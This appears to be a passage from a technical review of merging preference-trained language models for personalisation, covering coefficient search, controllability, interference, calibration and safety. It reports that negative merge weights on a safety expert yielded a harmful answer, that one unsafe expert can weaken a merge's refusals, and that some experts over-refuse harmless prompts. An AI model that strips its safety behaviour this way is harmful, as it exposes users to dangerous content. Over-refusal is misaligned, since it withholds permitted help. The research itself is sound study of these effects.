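Rame and colleagues reply that merging can help even when the user's reward is not linear in the training rewards. They merged captioning experts trained on BLEU1 and ROUGE, then scored the mixtures on other captioning metrics that no weighted sum of those two can reproduce. The merged models consistently improved on the two experts. The best λ depended on which training reward the new metric resembled. For BLEU2, which is similar to BLEU1, the best λ gave the ROUGE expert only a small weight. They suggest that developers keep adding experts for new and varied rewards, so that weighted sums of those rewards better approximate what users want.

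This answer is limited because all of these metrics compare a caption with the same human-written captions, so they tend to rise and fall together, and none of them sets a minimum requirement. More experts would help if users care about something the existing rewards miss, but no number of additional rewards would give fixed weights for a user with a strict safety threshold.

### Copying the weights or searching for λ

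If a user states weights, the easiest method is to set λ = μ, which requires no test answers. As the two-parameter example showed, this can miss the best mixture even when the weights describe the user perfectly. Whether copying the weights works also depends on how the developer trained the experts. Xie and colleagues trained theirs on mixtures of rewards instead of single ones. Suppose one expert's reward is 70 percent factuality and 30 percent completeness, and the other's is the reverse. Copying μ = (0.6, 0.4) gives factuality a weight of only 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. To get 0.6, λ has to be (0.75, 0.25). Xie and colleagues found that merged models did worse with copied weights than with corrected coefficients on all three pairs of rewards they tried.

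Testing random candidates for λ on validation prompts, as in the rewarded-soup recipe, doesn't require assuming that λ and μ match. The user's reward can take any form, including one with a safety minimum. Each candidate requires a round of text generation and scoring. With two experts, eleven candidates cover the single number to be chosen in steps of 0.1, but random candidates soon become too sparse when there are many experts or separate coefficients for different layers.

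### Letting a statistical model guide the search

A guided search uses the results so far to choose the next candidate. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, MOBO-Merge. For each objective, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untested mixture and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It then picks the mixture with the largest expected gain in hypervolume, builds and tests it, refits the Gaussian processes with the new result, and repeats.

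They tested it on two model families, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each family they merged an instruction-following model with a maths model, and then added a third model for code. Three merging rules gave the search different amounts of freedom:

- Plain averaging has one coefficient per model, so there is one free number for two models and two for three.
- Block-wise averaging splits the layers into four blocks with separate coefficients, which gives four or eight free numbers.
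- TIES drops small parameter changes and resolves conflicts of sign before it merges, with four or six free numbers.

The guided search began with 4 to 18 mixtures, depending on the setting, and then chose 100 more, while random search tested 100. Both searches used 30 percent of each benchmark's questions, and Agarwal and colleagues re-scored the best mixtures on the other 70 percent. The table gives the average hypervolume on those held-out questions over ten repetitions, with guided search first and random search second. Only numbers in the same row are comparable.

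| Models merged | Plain averaging | Block-wise averaging | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, two | 0.0659, 0.0664 | 0.0737, 0.0677 | 0.0847, 0.0739 |
| Qwen, three | 0.0131, 0.0129 | 0.0161, 0.0144 | 0.0184, 0.0145 |
| Llama, two | 0.1036, 0.1017 | 0.1057, 0.0879 | 0.1145, 0.0764 |
| Llama, three | 0.0430, 0.0367 | 0.0634, 0.0289 | 0.0429, 0.0055 |

Guided search won 11 of the 12 comparisons. It tested a few extra mixtures, which gave it a slight advantage but can hardly explain the largest gaps. It made almost no difference for plain averaging of two models, so a developer with two preference experts might as well try a simple grid. It mattered most when there were more coefficients to choose. On Llama, block-wise averaging did worse than plain averaging with random search but better with guided search. Extra coefficients can therefore make the result worse if the developer can't tune them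 well.

The search finds a whole Pareto front, so a developer can run it once and offer the resulting mixtures to many users. But these experiments merged models with different skills and scored them on questions with checkable answers. Rewards for tone or helpfulness are noisier, and merging experts trained on conflicting preferences might produce a front that is harder to predict.

### Controllability

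Controllability is how faithfully a model's behaviour follows changes in the preference weights. For example, if a user moves a slider towards brevity, the answers should get shorter. Xie and colleagues measure it by comparing the models for every pair of weight settings. A pair is correct if, on every objective, the setting with the higher weight also gets the higher reward. The score is the fraction of pairs that are correct.

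Suppose three users put weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on brevity, and their models score 3, 6 and 5 for brevity. Their completeness scores fall from 8 to 5 to 2, as they should. The second and third models are in the wrong order on brevity, but the other two pairs are ordered correctly, so the score is 2/3.

Xie and colleagues applied this to Llama-2 models with eleven weight settings, which make 55 pairs.

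| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Two summary rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mixing the experts' predictions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Merging experts trained on mixed rewards | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The rewarded soup got about nine of the 55 pairs wrong for helpfulness and harmlessness, and none for the other two combinations. Rewards-in-Context trains one model to read target rewards as numbers in its prompt, and language models have trouble following small differences between numbers. On the summaries, Rewards-in-Context had the largest hypervolume of the four methods, 1.23 against 0.61 for the rewarded soup, but only six of its eleven models were on its own front. A method can therefore produce better summaries overall while responding less reliably to what a user asks for.

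The score checks only the order of the rewards, so a slider that raises brevity from 5.00 to 5.01 over its whole range gets the maximum score. It can also penalise an improvement. In the image experiments of Rame and colleagues, mixing in a little of the cafe expert raised the ava reward, which is good for every user but puts those mixtures in the wrong order.

A perfect score is practically impossible with three objectives. If two users put the same weight on one objective, the formula counts the pair as correct only if their models get exactly equal rewards for it. On the grid of 66 settings in steps of 0.1, 660 of the 2,145 pairs share a weight, so even an ideal method would score about 0.69. Xie and colleagues tabulate scores only for two objectives, where any two different settings differ in both weights.

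### Learning the coefficients from a user's choices

Users find it easier to say which of two answers they like than to write down numbers. Shen and colleagues turn such choices into coefficients with a method called Bayesian Pairwise Merging. For each pair of answers, reward functions score both, and the method records how the answers differ on each objective. It divides these differences by the largest of them, so only their proportions count. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability of the user's choice:

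P(A over B) = σ((w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ)/τ)

Here w are the user's unknown weights, d are the scaled differences, and τ controls how consistently the user follows the weights. Suppose answer A is far briefer than B but somewhat less complete, so that d = (1, −0.5), and τ is 0.5. A user with weights (0.8, 0.2) would choose A 80 percent of the time, and a user with weights (0.2, 0.8) would choose it 40 percent of the time. If the user chooses A, the odds of the first set of weights over the second double. The method starts from a distribution with equal expected weights, updates it after every choice, and uses its mean as λ.

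A user's choices give no information about an objective on which the answers never differ, and a few choices generally give little information at all. In simulations with 10 or 25 choices, the method's uncertainty ranges were about as wide as before any choices were included. Even so, 10 choices were enough for the merged models to beat an equal merge on all three tasks (radiology summaries, image captions and short stories).

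Bayesian Pairwise Merging compares less favourably with other methods. Each cell shows the percentage of decided comparisons it won after 100 choices per simulated user.

| Rival method | Summaries | Captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that a language model guesses from a description of the user | 60 | 72 | 59 |
| Equal merge, with written rules inferred from the choices | 74 | 48 | 44 |
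| Maximum likelihood, the same model without prior assumptions | 28 | 45 | 43 |
| Coefficient estimator adapted from Spectral Souping | 24 | 16 | 33 |
| A separate model trained with DPO on the user's choices | 38 | 8 | 36 |

Maximum likelihood takes the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. It did better than the Bayesian estimate on all three tasks, probably because the Bayesian estimate stays closer to equal weights, and with 16 to 29 experts an equal merge gives each one very little influence. The estimator from Spectral Souping, which has the advantage of allowing negative coefficients, did better still. Some of that gap may come from the merging, because Shen and colleagues merged its adapters exactly but, for their own method, averaged the two factors of each adapter separately, the shortcut that adds stray cross terms.

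Training a separate model for each user also beat merging on every task. With 500 choices, however, the merged models caught up with the separate models on stories and beat them on summaries, but on captions they still won only 16 percent of comparisons. For the row with written rules, a language model read the user's choices and wrote principles that explained them, and the equal merge received these as instructions. This worked slightly better than tuning λ on captions and stories, so some of what can be learned about a user from their choices may be easier to convey in words than in weights.

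Language models simulated nearly all of these users. In the only test with human judgements, one of the paper's authors judged answers under two user descriptions, and that author's preferences reversed when the description changed.

Shen and colleagues take the objectives as fixed in advance, but they describe two 2025 methods, PReF and LoRe, that learn the objectives from many users' choices and then estimate each new user's weights on them. These methods could uncover preferences no developer thought to train for, though they require data from other users.

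### Spectral Souping

Spectral Souping, Chow and colleagues' method, learns a user's coefficients while the user interacts with the model. The developer trains a library of experts beforehand, with a loss like DPO's. For general questions, Chow and colleagues made 30 sets of weights, each favoring one of four qualities (helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions), and trained one expert on the choices each set implied. For image prompts, they used 32 simulated users. For sleep coaching, they trained 15 experts, one for each of the high, medium and low levels of five personality traits.

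The online stage does not need reward models. For each expert k and each pair of answers, the method computes how much more the expert favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. Call this Δₖ. The probability of the user's choice is then

P(chosen over rejected) = σ(λ₁Δ₁ + … + λₙΔₙ)

Fitting λ is an ordinary logistic regression, which is quick to compute. Chow and colleagues also give a version that updates λ after every choice. Suppose there are two experts, and both coefficients start at zero with a variance of one. If the user's first choice has Δ = (2, −1), the first expert agrees with the user and the second disagrees. After that one choice, the coefficients become about 0.44 and −0.22. A choice that the current λ already predicted changes them much less.

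When the finished model mixes next-token scores, the reference model gets whatever share the experts' coefficients leave over. In the theory, the experts differ only in the output layer, so mixing scores and averaging weights give the same model. In the experiments, the experts had adapters throughout the network, so the two methods give different models, and mixing scores requires running every expert in the mixture for each token.

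Chow and colleagues argue that any user's ideal model is a combination of a limited number of experts, provided every reward is a linear function of the features the reference model computes. They also bound how far a mixture can fall short of that ideal. They acknowledge that the bound stays above zero even if the library of experts covers every possible preference, so it cannot show that a mixture is close to optimal.

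Their experiments also indicate how many numbers it takes to describe a user. Removing experts at random made results steadily worse, with a sharp drop below 7 experts for general questions, 5 for image prompts and 13 for sleep coaching. The general questions involved only four qualities, so one expert per quality was not enough. Coaching required almost all 15 experts in the library. The simulated users there judged tone, understanding and the quality of the plan, which do not correspond neatly to personality traits. A few weights seem to describe a user well only if the developer happened to choose the right objectives.

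### How far personalisation should go

Methods that infer what people want also raise the question of how much a model should adapt to each person. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, argue that ordinary preference training already personalises models in a sense, but to the wrong people. It often relies on fewer than a hundred paid raters, mostly in the United States, and in one project five contractors supplied half the data. Everyone else gets a model adapted to those raters' tastes and the developer's instructions. Adapting to each user would serve people whose dialect, culture or needs differ from the majority's.

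They also set out the risks. A model that learns what a user likes to hear may confirm that user's existing opinions, which could deepen political divisions across society. Users may grow too dependent on it. Developers would collect sensitive data and might sort people into categories without their consent. The coefficients in the sleep-coaching experiment illustrate this last risk, since a user's mixture of personality experts is close to a personality profile.

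Kirk and colleagues wrote before personalised language models were in wide use. Their argument that personalisation could increase polarisation rests mainly on social media and recommendation systems, along with evidence that preference training makes models more likely to repeat a user's own views. This evidence is a reason for caution more than a measurement of the effect. The risk also depends on what the model adapts. Almost all the traits that Jang and colleagues let users declare concern style, and a user who gets short, sarcastic answers still gets the same facts. Polarisation would be a greater concern with an expert trained on political values.

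Their proposal divides the decisions among three tiers, and no tier can override the one above it.

1. The company that provides the model blocks content that is likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence, for everyone.

2. The model provider or the company that builds the application adds its own rules, such as a house style or a requirement to present several views on contested topics.

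3. The user decides the rest.

In a merged model, the developer's choice of experts belongs to the second tier and μ belongs to the third. The first tier cannot be another expert in the mixture, because a user could set its weight to zero. It has to be a separate safeguard or something that every expert retains from training. Rame and colleagues support personalisation within bounds and suggest that experts trained on carefully inspected rewards could set those bounds. Such bounds hold only while the developer does the merging. Anyone who can download the experts can choose any λ, including one with a negative weight for harmlessness.

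## What merged models lose in capability and coherence

A user who asks for short, friendly answers still expects the model to get sums right and to refuse dangerous requests. Merged models can lose general abilities like these, along with part of what their experts learned, although the fourth premise assumes that abilities survive merging even when no reward measured them. Averaging weakens every update, and one update can damage another. In extreme cases, the merged model's text stops making sense. But averaging can also restore an ability that earlier training had removed.

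### Dilution

When the coefficients sum to one, each of N equally weighted experts contributes only 1/N of its update. Suppose the updates have the same length and are at right angles to one another, and each reward is a quadratic hill with its expert at the top. Suppose also that each reward depends only on its own expert's direction. An equal merge then covers 1/N of the distance to each peak. The reward it still lacks grows with the square of the remaining distance, so it keeps this share of each expert's gain over the reference model:

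1 − (1 − 1/N)²

Merging three experts keeps about 56 percent of their gains, and merging ten keeps 19 percent. These shares are larger than a third and a tenth because a quadratic reward rises fastest at the start of the move toward its peak.

The merged model keeps less of the gain if each reward falls equally fast in every direction from its peak. Each of the other N − 1 experts then moves the merged model sideways by 1/N of an update, which removes 1/N² of the gain, so exactly 1/N remains.

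| Experts | Gain kept if rewards ignore the other directions | Gain kept on round hills |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 56% | 33% |
| 5 | 36% | 20% |
| 10 | 19% | 10% |

Developers can undo the dilution from averaging if each expert's update affects only its own reward, because adding all the updates at full strength then recovers every gain. They can't if each reward falls off equally in every direction from its own expert and the updates are orthogonal and equally large. In that case, giving each of the N experts a coefficient of s keeps 2s − Ns² of each gain. This is greatest at s = 1/N, the plain average, so larger coefficients keep less. Preferences are probably closer to this second case than separate tasks are, because every reward scores the same answer.

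Mixing predictions instead of weights doesn't avoid the problem. Shi and colleagues mixed the next-token predictions of three models, one trained for code, one for safety and one for generally good answers. The table shows how scores on a coding test and a reasoning test changed with the coding model's share.

| Coding model's share | Coding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (alone) | 41.7 | 49.1 |
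| 0.75 | 45.1 | 53.0 |
| 0.57 | 35.4 | 55.0 |
| 0.33 | 22.0 | 55.7 |

An equal mixture of the three models did worse at coding than even the weakest of them alone, which scored 26.2. Dilution alone would lower the score towards those of the other two models but not below them, so the models must also have interfered with each other. On reasoning, where all three were about equally good, every mixture did better than any individual model.

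### Opposed and overlapping updates

Interference is the damage that one expert's update does to what another has learned. If one expert raises a parameter by 0.04 and the other lowers it by 0.03, their average raises it by only 0.005. If the second expert had left the parameter unchanged, dilution alone would have reduced the increase to 0.02, so the second expert's update cancels most of what dilution would have left.

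A clash like this means little by itself, because two unrelated updates disagree in sign on about half of all parameters. Over the whole network, the clashes and agreements roughly cancel out. Cosine similarity measures what is left. It is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite updates. If two updates have the same length and a cosine of c, their average moves (1 + c)/2 of the way along the first expert's direction. A quadratic reward that depends only on this direction keeps

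1 − ((1 − c)/2)²

of the first expert's gain. That is 94 percent for c = 0.5, 75 percent for c = 0, 44 percent for c = −0.5 and nothing for c = −1.

The formula leaves out two other ways experts can interfere with each other. Two experts may use the same part of the network for different purposes, or one expert's update may be much larger than the other's.

### A large update against a small one

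Two nearly perpendicular updates can still merge badly. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) reports this for two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model. One copy learned to grade how harmful a medical prompt is, from 0 to 3. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The table shows percentages for each copy and for their plain average.

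| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading expert | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal expert | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Average of the two | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |

The averaged model kept 88 percent of the refusal expert's gain but only 16 percent of the grading expert's. It also refused 19 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 7 percent for the starting model.

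The two updates were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.011, so opposed directions cannot explain the loss. Choudhary and colleagues attribute it to a difference in the size of the updates. The refusal expert had trained on 262,000 examples and the grading expert on 9,000, and in every layer the refusal update was four to five times as long as the grading update.

The same asymmetry would appear if each reward simply fell with the square of the distance from its expert's weights. If two experts' updates are perpendicular and one is 4.5 times as long as the other, their average keeps 74 percent of the gain from the longer update. But the average also includes half of the longer update, which is more than twice the length of the shorter one and perpendicular to it. That sideways step lowers the second expert's reward by about five times what the shorter update had gained.

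But the size of the parameter changes doesn't fully explain the loss in grading. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal expert on only 9,000 examples, which left about a fortieth as many large parameter changes, yet grading did not recover. The new averaged model graded 10.5 percent of prompts correctly, slightly fewer than before, and refused 58.8 percent of jailbreaks. A model merged with another rule, which randomly drops parts of each update, graded 20.0 percent correctly but refused only 29.2 percent of jailbreaks.

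Random guessing among the four grades would do better than either average. The starting model almost never gives a valid grade, so half of the grading expert's update may be too little to make the model answer in the right form. Averaging the grading expert with the unchanged starting model would test this. The two skills also require different responses to the same harmful prompt, one a grade and the other a refusal, with no intermediate answer.

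The experts also relied on many of the same parts of the network. The model has 104 attention heads, units that each compute a separate pattern of attention between tokens. The grading expert relied on 76 of them and the refusal expert on 63, with 46 in common. Four merging methods each produced a model that still depended on 49 to 65 percent of the grading expert's heads, but with the weights of those heads averaged, none of the merged models graded more than 12.9 percent of prompts correctly.

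This was one pair of experts on a very small model, and both learned from example answers instead of rewards. Preference experts trained by one developer with one method should have updates that are more similar in size. Mixing methods could recreate the imbalance, since Ren and colleagues measured a supervised maths update about eight times as long as the one from reinforcement learning.

### Merging helpful, honest and harmless experts

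In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test with two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used DPO on ten preference datasets to train five experts from each model. Three specialised in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness respectively, and the other two combined helpfulness with either honesty or harmlessness. The table compares each starting model with a rewarded soup of its five experts. Higher is better in every row.

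| Test | Llama, start | Llama, soup | Mistral, start | Mistral, soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH) | 28.1 | 29.6 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 53.1 | 57.9 | 28.7 | 30.5 |
| Coding (MBPP+) | 59.0 | 60.9 | 26.5 | 26.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.2 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 60.7 |
| Avoiding made-up facts (HaluEval-Wild) | 53.5 | 57.6 | 62.2 | 60.7 |
| Safety (SALAD-Bench) | 91.2 | 90.9 | 78.1 | 81.4 |
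| Avoiding needless refusals (OR-Bench) | 27.0 | 50.1 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

Neither model lost much ability in maths, coding or knowledge, which supports the fourth premise. The largest decline on tests of these skills was the Mistral soup's fall from 46.2 to 45.1 on school maths problems, which the table leaves out. The gains are mostly small too. Of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, the Llama soup solved eight more than the starting model and the Mistral soup three more.

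Merging improved honesty less reliably. On Llama, the soup made up fewer facts than any of the five experts. On Mistral, it scored below the starting model and 4.5 points below the honesty expert's 65.2. The expert for helpfulness and harmlessness had dropped to 50.6 on this test, which probably lowered the soup's score.

Yang and colleagues summarise each method by averaging its relative gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The soup gained 9.60 percent on Llama and lost 0.16 percent on Mistral. Two thirds of the Llama gain came from harmlessness, which is the average of the safety and needless-refusal scores. The safety score fell slightly, so the harmlessness gain came entirely from answering more harmless questions.

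Yang and colleagues also trained single models on all the data at once, choosing the mixture in three ways. The Llama soup beat two of these models but not the best one, which gained 10.16 percent. The Mistral soup lost to all three. They conclude that merging is better than mixing data, but their support for this comes from more elaborate merging rules than a weighted average.

They say that helpfulness training improves all three objectives, while honesty and harmlessness training weaken each other. Their tables support this only in part. On Mistral, the helpfulness expert made up more facts and scored lower on safety than the starting model. On Llama, harmlessness training reduced the honesty score by only 0.2 points, which could easily be noise. Honesty training did lower the OR-Bench score on both models, from 27.0 to 22.0 and from 74.7 to 60.8, so the honesty experts also learned to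 refuse more.

Adding experts may make interference worse. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues merged three, six, nine and twelve experts trained for the same three objectives. Suppressing outlying parameter changes improved the result, and the improvement grew with the number of experts. They infer that each expert adds some noise from its preference data and that this noise accumulates.

### Safety lost through one expert

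Every preference expert inherits its safety training from the reference model, but later training can weaken it. An expert trained only for humour, for example, might stop refusing some dangerous requests, and its update would carry that change into the merged model. In a 2024 paper subtitled "One bad model spoils the bunch", Hammoud and colleagues showed that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result less safe, as Choudhary and colleagues recount.

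An unsafe expert with a one-third share of a merge can pass on more than a third of its loss in safety. A model either refuses a request or answers it, so a small change can make the model answer a prompt that it had only narrowly refused. This did not happen in the milder case of the five experts that Yang and colleagues merged. On Mistral, the helpfulness expert's safety score was 74.8, below the starting model's 78.1, but the other four scored higher than the starting model and the soup reached 81.4.

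Averaging can also restore safety. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) interpolated between two updates to Llama-3 models, one for expertise in medicine or finance and one for alignment. The resulting models were substantially safer and lost little or none of their expertise. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) averaged a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning on a new task. This reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the task, without extra safety data.

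The second result suggests that developers of preference experts could give the reference model a share of the mixture. This would dilute the experts further, because their shares would have to shrink.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a merged model's safety may vary with the capability in use. A model could, for instance, refuse a dangerous request in ordinary conversation but comply when the same request comes as a coding task. An average safety score may hide such differences. The survey recommends checking each capability separately and testing with adversarial prompts.

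### General helpfulness in Personalized Soups

When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers for general helpfulness, ordinary RLHF, the only method trained for generally preferred answers, did best. Personalized Soups, Prompted-MORL and multitask imitation did about as well as the untuned model. Preference prompting did clearly worse than all of them.

This result does not show that merging made the model less capable. Half of the eight users asked for unfriendly answers and half for answers that only a PhD student could follow, so a judge unaware of these requests would mark down the model for following them. The comparison with prompting is more informative. Both methods give the model the same instructions, and those instructions alone lowered its general helpfulness. With the merged experts, its helpfulness returned to about the level of the untuned model, so the experts seem to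 have helped it follow the instructions without making its answers less helpful.

Helpfulness judgements can also miss factual errors, and the sample answers about bananas contain several. The answer written to be elementary, informative and unfriendly calls a banana a fruit, then says it is not one in the traditional sense because it has no seeds, then calls it a fruit again. A sassy answer denies that a banana is a fruit at all. Jang and colleagues print no answers from the separate experts for comparison. Tulu-7B was a weak model by present standards, so it might have made the same mistakes without merging.

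### Recovering ability by averaging with an earlier model

Training a model to be helpful and safe often makes it worse at other things, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. In 2023, Lin and colleagues tried to reduce it by averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF. They measured the averaged model's accuracy on standard tasks and how well it predicted held-out text.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) examines calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with 90 percent confidence and 40 are right, the gap is 0.5. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap for each group, so lower is better. The table shows how instruction tuning changed three models' results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test.

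| Model | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9%, 29.8% | 0.02, 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4%, 39.8% | 0.02, 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6%, 43.1% | 0.06, 0.45 |

Accuracy changed by a few points at most, but calibration got much worse. On GPQA, another hard test, the models' average confidence rose from about 40 percent to over 90 percent without a matching rise in accuracy.

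Hu and colleagues then averaged each pre-trained model with its instruction-tuned version. Many of the averages were better calibrated than the tuned model and at least as accurate. For the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, the best average beat the tuned model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by more than four percentage points. With Llama-3.1-8B, a mixture of 70 percent tuned and 30 percent pre-trained weights scored 33.0 percent on GPQA, compared with 29.1 for the tuned model and 31.5 for the pre-trained one. The mixture's calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model.

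The averaged models also gave more varied answers and were better at predicting how groups of people respond to questions. Equal weights worked well across tests for the larger models, while small models gained little from averaging and were more sensitive to the exact coefficient.

As the share of pre-trained weights grew, the models also became worse at following instructions and wrote more toxic text. Their scores for hazardous knowledge stayed about the same, and none of the averaged models was less safe than the pre-trained model. A developer who wants to recover calibration this way has to decide how much instruction-following to give up and how much added toxicity to accept.

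Merging preference experts resembles this procedure because it shrinks each expert's update towards the reference model. An ability that only one of five experts damaged should largely recover, since that expert's update counts for only a fifth. Damage that all five share does not shrink, because their coefficients sum to one. If every preference run makes the model overconfident in the same way, the merged model will be just as overconfident. To reduce shared damage, the developer would have to include the reference model in the average. This would not restore calibration lost in instruction tuning, which the reference model already lacks.

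This is a prediction from the arithmetic. Yang and colleagues tested for made-up facts but not calibration, and a model can make fewer factual mistakes while remaining far too confident in the ones it makes.

### Fluency in short and long answers

Rame and colleagues checked the fluency of their merged summarisers by measuring perplexity, which is low when another language model can easily predict a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the other model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. As the merging coefficient shifted from one expert to the other, perplexity changed smoothly between the experts' values. If the merged models had begun to break down, perplexity would probably have peaked partway between the two.

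This is reassuring only for short texts, because the summaries were 16 to 32 tokens long. If merging added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious slip at each token, about 97 percent of 32-token answers would contain no such slip, compared with about 60 percent of 512-token answers. Low perplexity also doesn't rule out some failures. A text that repeats one word is very easy to predict, and a text can contradict itself even if every sentence is fluent.

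The sample answers from Personalized Soups are longer, and several contain garbled words, such as "herblmdal". The answer meant to be elementary, informative and friendly switches to capital letters partway through and then asks, "What you call a Bananas end is what you call its roots?" One of the answers meant to be unfriendly ends by offering the user more help. These are single samples for one prompt, so they show that such failures occur but not how often.

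*Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that some imprecision is unavoidable because merging controls the output only indirectly. A change to the parameters passes through a long and complex computation before it affects the text. This could explain why a trait sometimes drops out of an answer. Merged models do still respond to the coefficients. In earlier tests by the same team, rewarded soups ranked every setting correctly for two of three pairs of rewards.

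Yang and colleagues tested multi-turn conversation with MT-Bench, in which a judge scores a model's replies to a question and a follow-up out of ten. The Llama soup scored 8.32, compared with 8.25 for the starting model, and the Mistral soup scored 7.48, compared with 7.55. Merging evidently did not stop these models from handling a follow-up question. But MT-Bench measures only the quality of the replies. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Jang and colleagues tested whether a model that starts out concise and friendly is still both after twenty turns.

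Personalized Soups does not test what happens when someone combines contradictory traits, because each of its eight users picks only one trait from each opposing pair. Averaging a concise expert model with a very informative one might produce medium-length answers, or long answers to some prompts and short ones to others. Both outcomes could give the same average reward, but only the first would satisfy a user who wanted medium-length answers.

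### Coefficients outside the usual range

Text breaks down much more visibly outside this range, as in the earlier test with weights of 3 and −2. Shi and colleagues also tried a weight of 5 on the expert trained for better answers and −4 on the one trained for safer answers. When asked about arson, the merged model just repeated the word "Start". Combining the two experts' predictions with the same weights gave a readable but harmful answer, which was the purpose of the negative weight on safety.

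By the earlier estimate, the approximation error at these weights can be 80 times as large as at the midpoint. Combining predictions leaves both experts' parameters unchanged and extrapolates only the final scores, so each expert still processes the text normally. This made larger steps possible, up to a point. The helpfulness score of the combined predictions rose from 7.28 for the first expert alone to 8.68 at weights of 4 and −3, then fell to 7.49 at 5 and −4.

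Hu and colleagues also found that performance collapsed when they extrapolated from the pre-trained model past the instruction-tuned one, so they kept their coefficients between 0 and 1. Yet *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes work by Zheng and colleagues in which extrapolating in the direction of an alignment update sped up alignment. The size of the original update may explain the difference. Going 10 percent past a short round of preference training can change the model much less than going 10 percent past the full update from a pre-trained model to its released instruction-tuned version.

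## Changing the experts or the merging rule

Averaging misses some good compromises, and it lets one expert's update damage another's. Researchers have tried to fix both problems while still producing one set of weights that runs as fast as an ordinary model. Some train the experts differently, while others keep the experts and replace the weighted average with a more selective rule.

### Experts trained on mixtures of rewards

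In a rewarded soup, each expert learns from a single reward. In Bone Soup, Xie and colleagues instead train each expert on a mixture of rewards, in which one has a dominant share β and the others split the rest equally. With three objectives and β = 0.6, the factuality expert's reward is 60 percent factuality, 20 percent relevance and 20 percent completeness.

The two-parameter example shows why this can help. Its single-reward experts are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the best model for a user with equal weights is at (2, −0.6), off the line between them. Experts trained on 60/40 mixtures of the same rewards end up at about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Their midpoint, (2, −0.58), loses only 0.0006 of the weighted reward, compared with 0.9 for the midpoint of the single-reward experts. The best compromises lie along a curve, and the mixture-trained experts are close together on it, so the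 short line between them stays nearer the curve than the longer line between the single-reward experts.

### From preference weights to coefficients

Because the experts' rewards overlap, setting λ = μ no longer gives users the mixture they asked for. To correct this, Xie and colleagues put the shares in a matrix B with one column per expert. It has β on the diagonal and (1 − β)/(n − 1) everywhere else. They call it a symmetric circulant matrix, because each row is the row above it shifted by one place. Merging with coefficients λ corresponds to the reward mixture Bλ. That mixture should equal μ, so

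λ = B⁻¹μ

For two objectives and β = 0.6, the rows of B are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and the rows of its inverse are (3, −2) and (−2, 3). A user with μ = (0.5, 0.5) gets

λ₁ = 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5

λ₂ = −2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5

A user with μ = (0.9, 0.1) gets

λ₁ = 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 2.5

λ₂ = −2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = −1.5

One coefficient has to be negative here, because both experts give the second reward a weight of at least 40 percent and this user wants only 10. With β = 0.6, this happens for every user whose weights are outside the range from 40 to 60 percent, which is 8 of the 11 settings in steps of 0.1. Xie and colleagues keep the negative coefficients and regard them as extrapolation that may reach good models no ordinary average can.

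For μ = (1, 0), the coefficients are 3 and −2. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, a model merged with these coefficients repeated a single word. The risk is smaller here because the experts are closer together. If they are a fifth as far apart as single-reward experts would be, the approximation error at 3 and −2 is about the same as at the midpoint of an ordinary rewarded soup.

A merged model can produce readable text and still be the wrong compromise. The table shows how much weighted reward each of three users loses in the two-parameter example, compared with the best possible model for that user.

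| Experts | μ = (0.5, 0.5) | μ = (0.9, 0.1) | μ = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rewards, λ = μ | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Mixtures with β = 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Mixtures with β = 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.87 |

A low β suits users with balanced tastes and hurts those who care about only one thing. Xie and colleagues also warn that if β is too small, the experts barely differ and the merged models respond less reliably to preferences.

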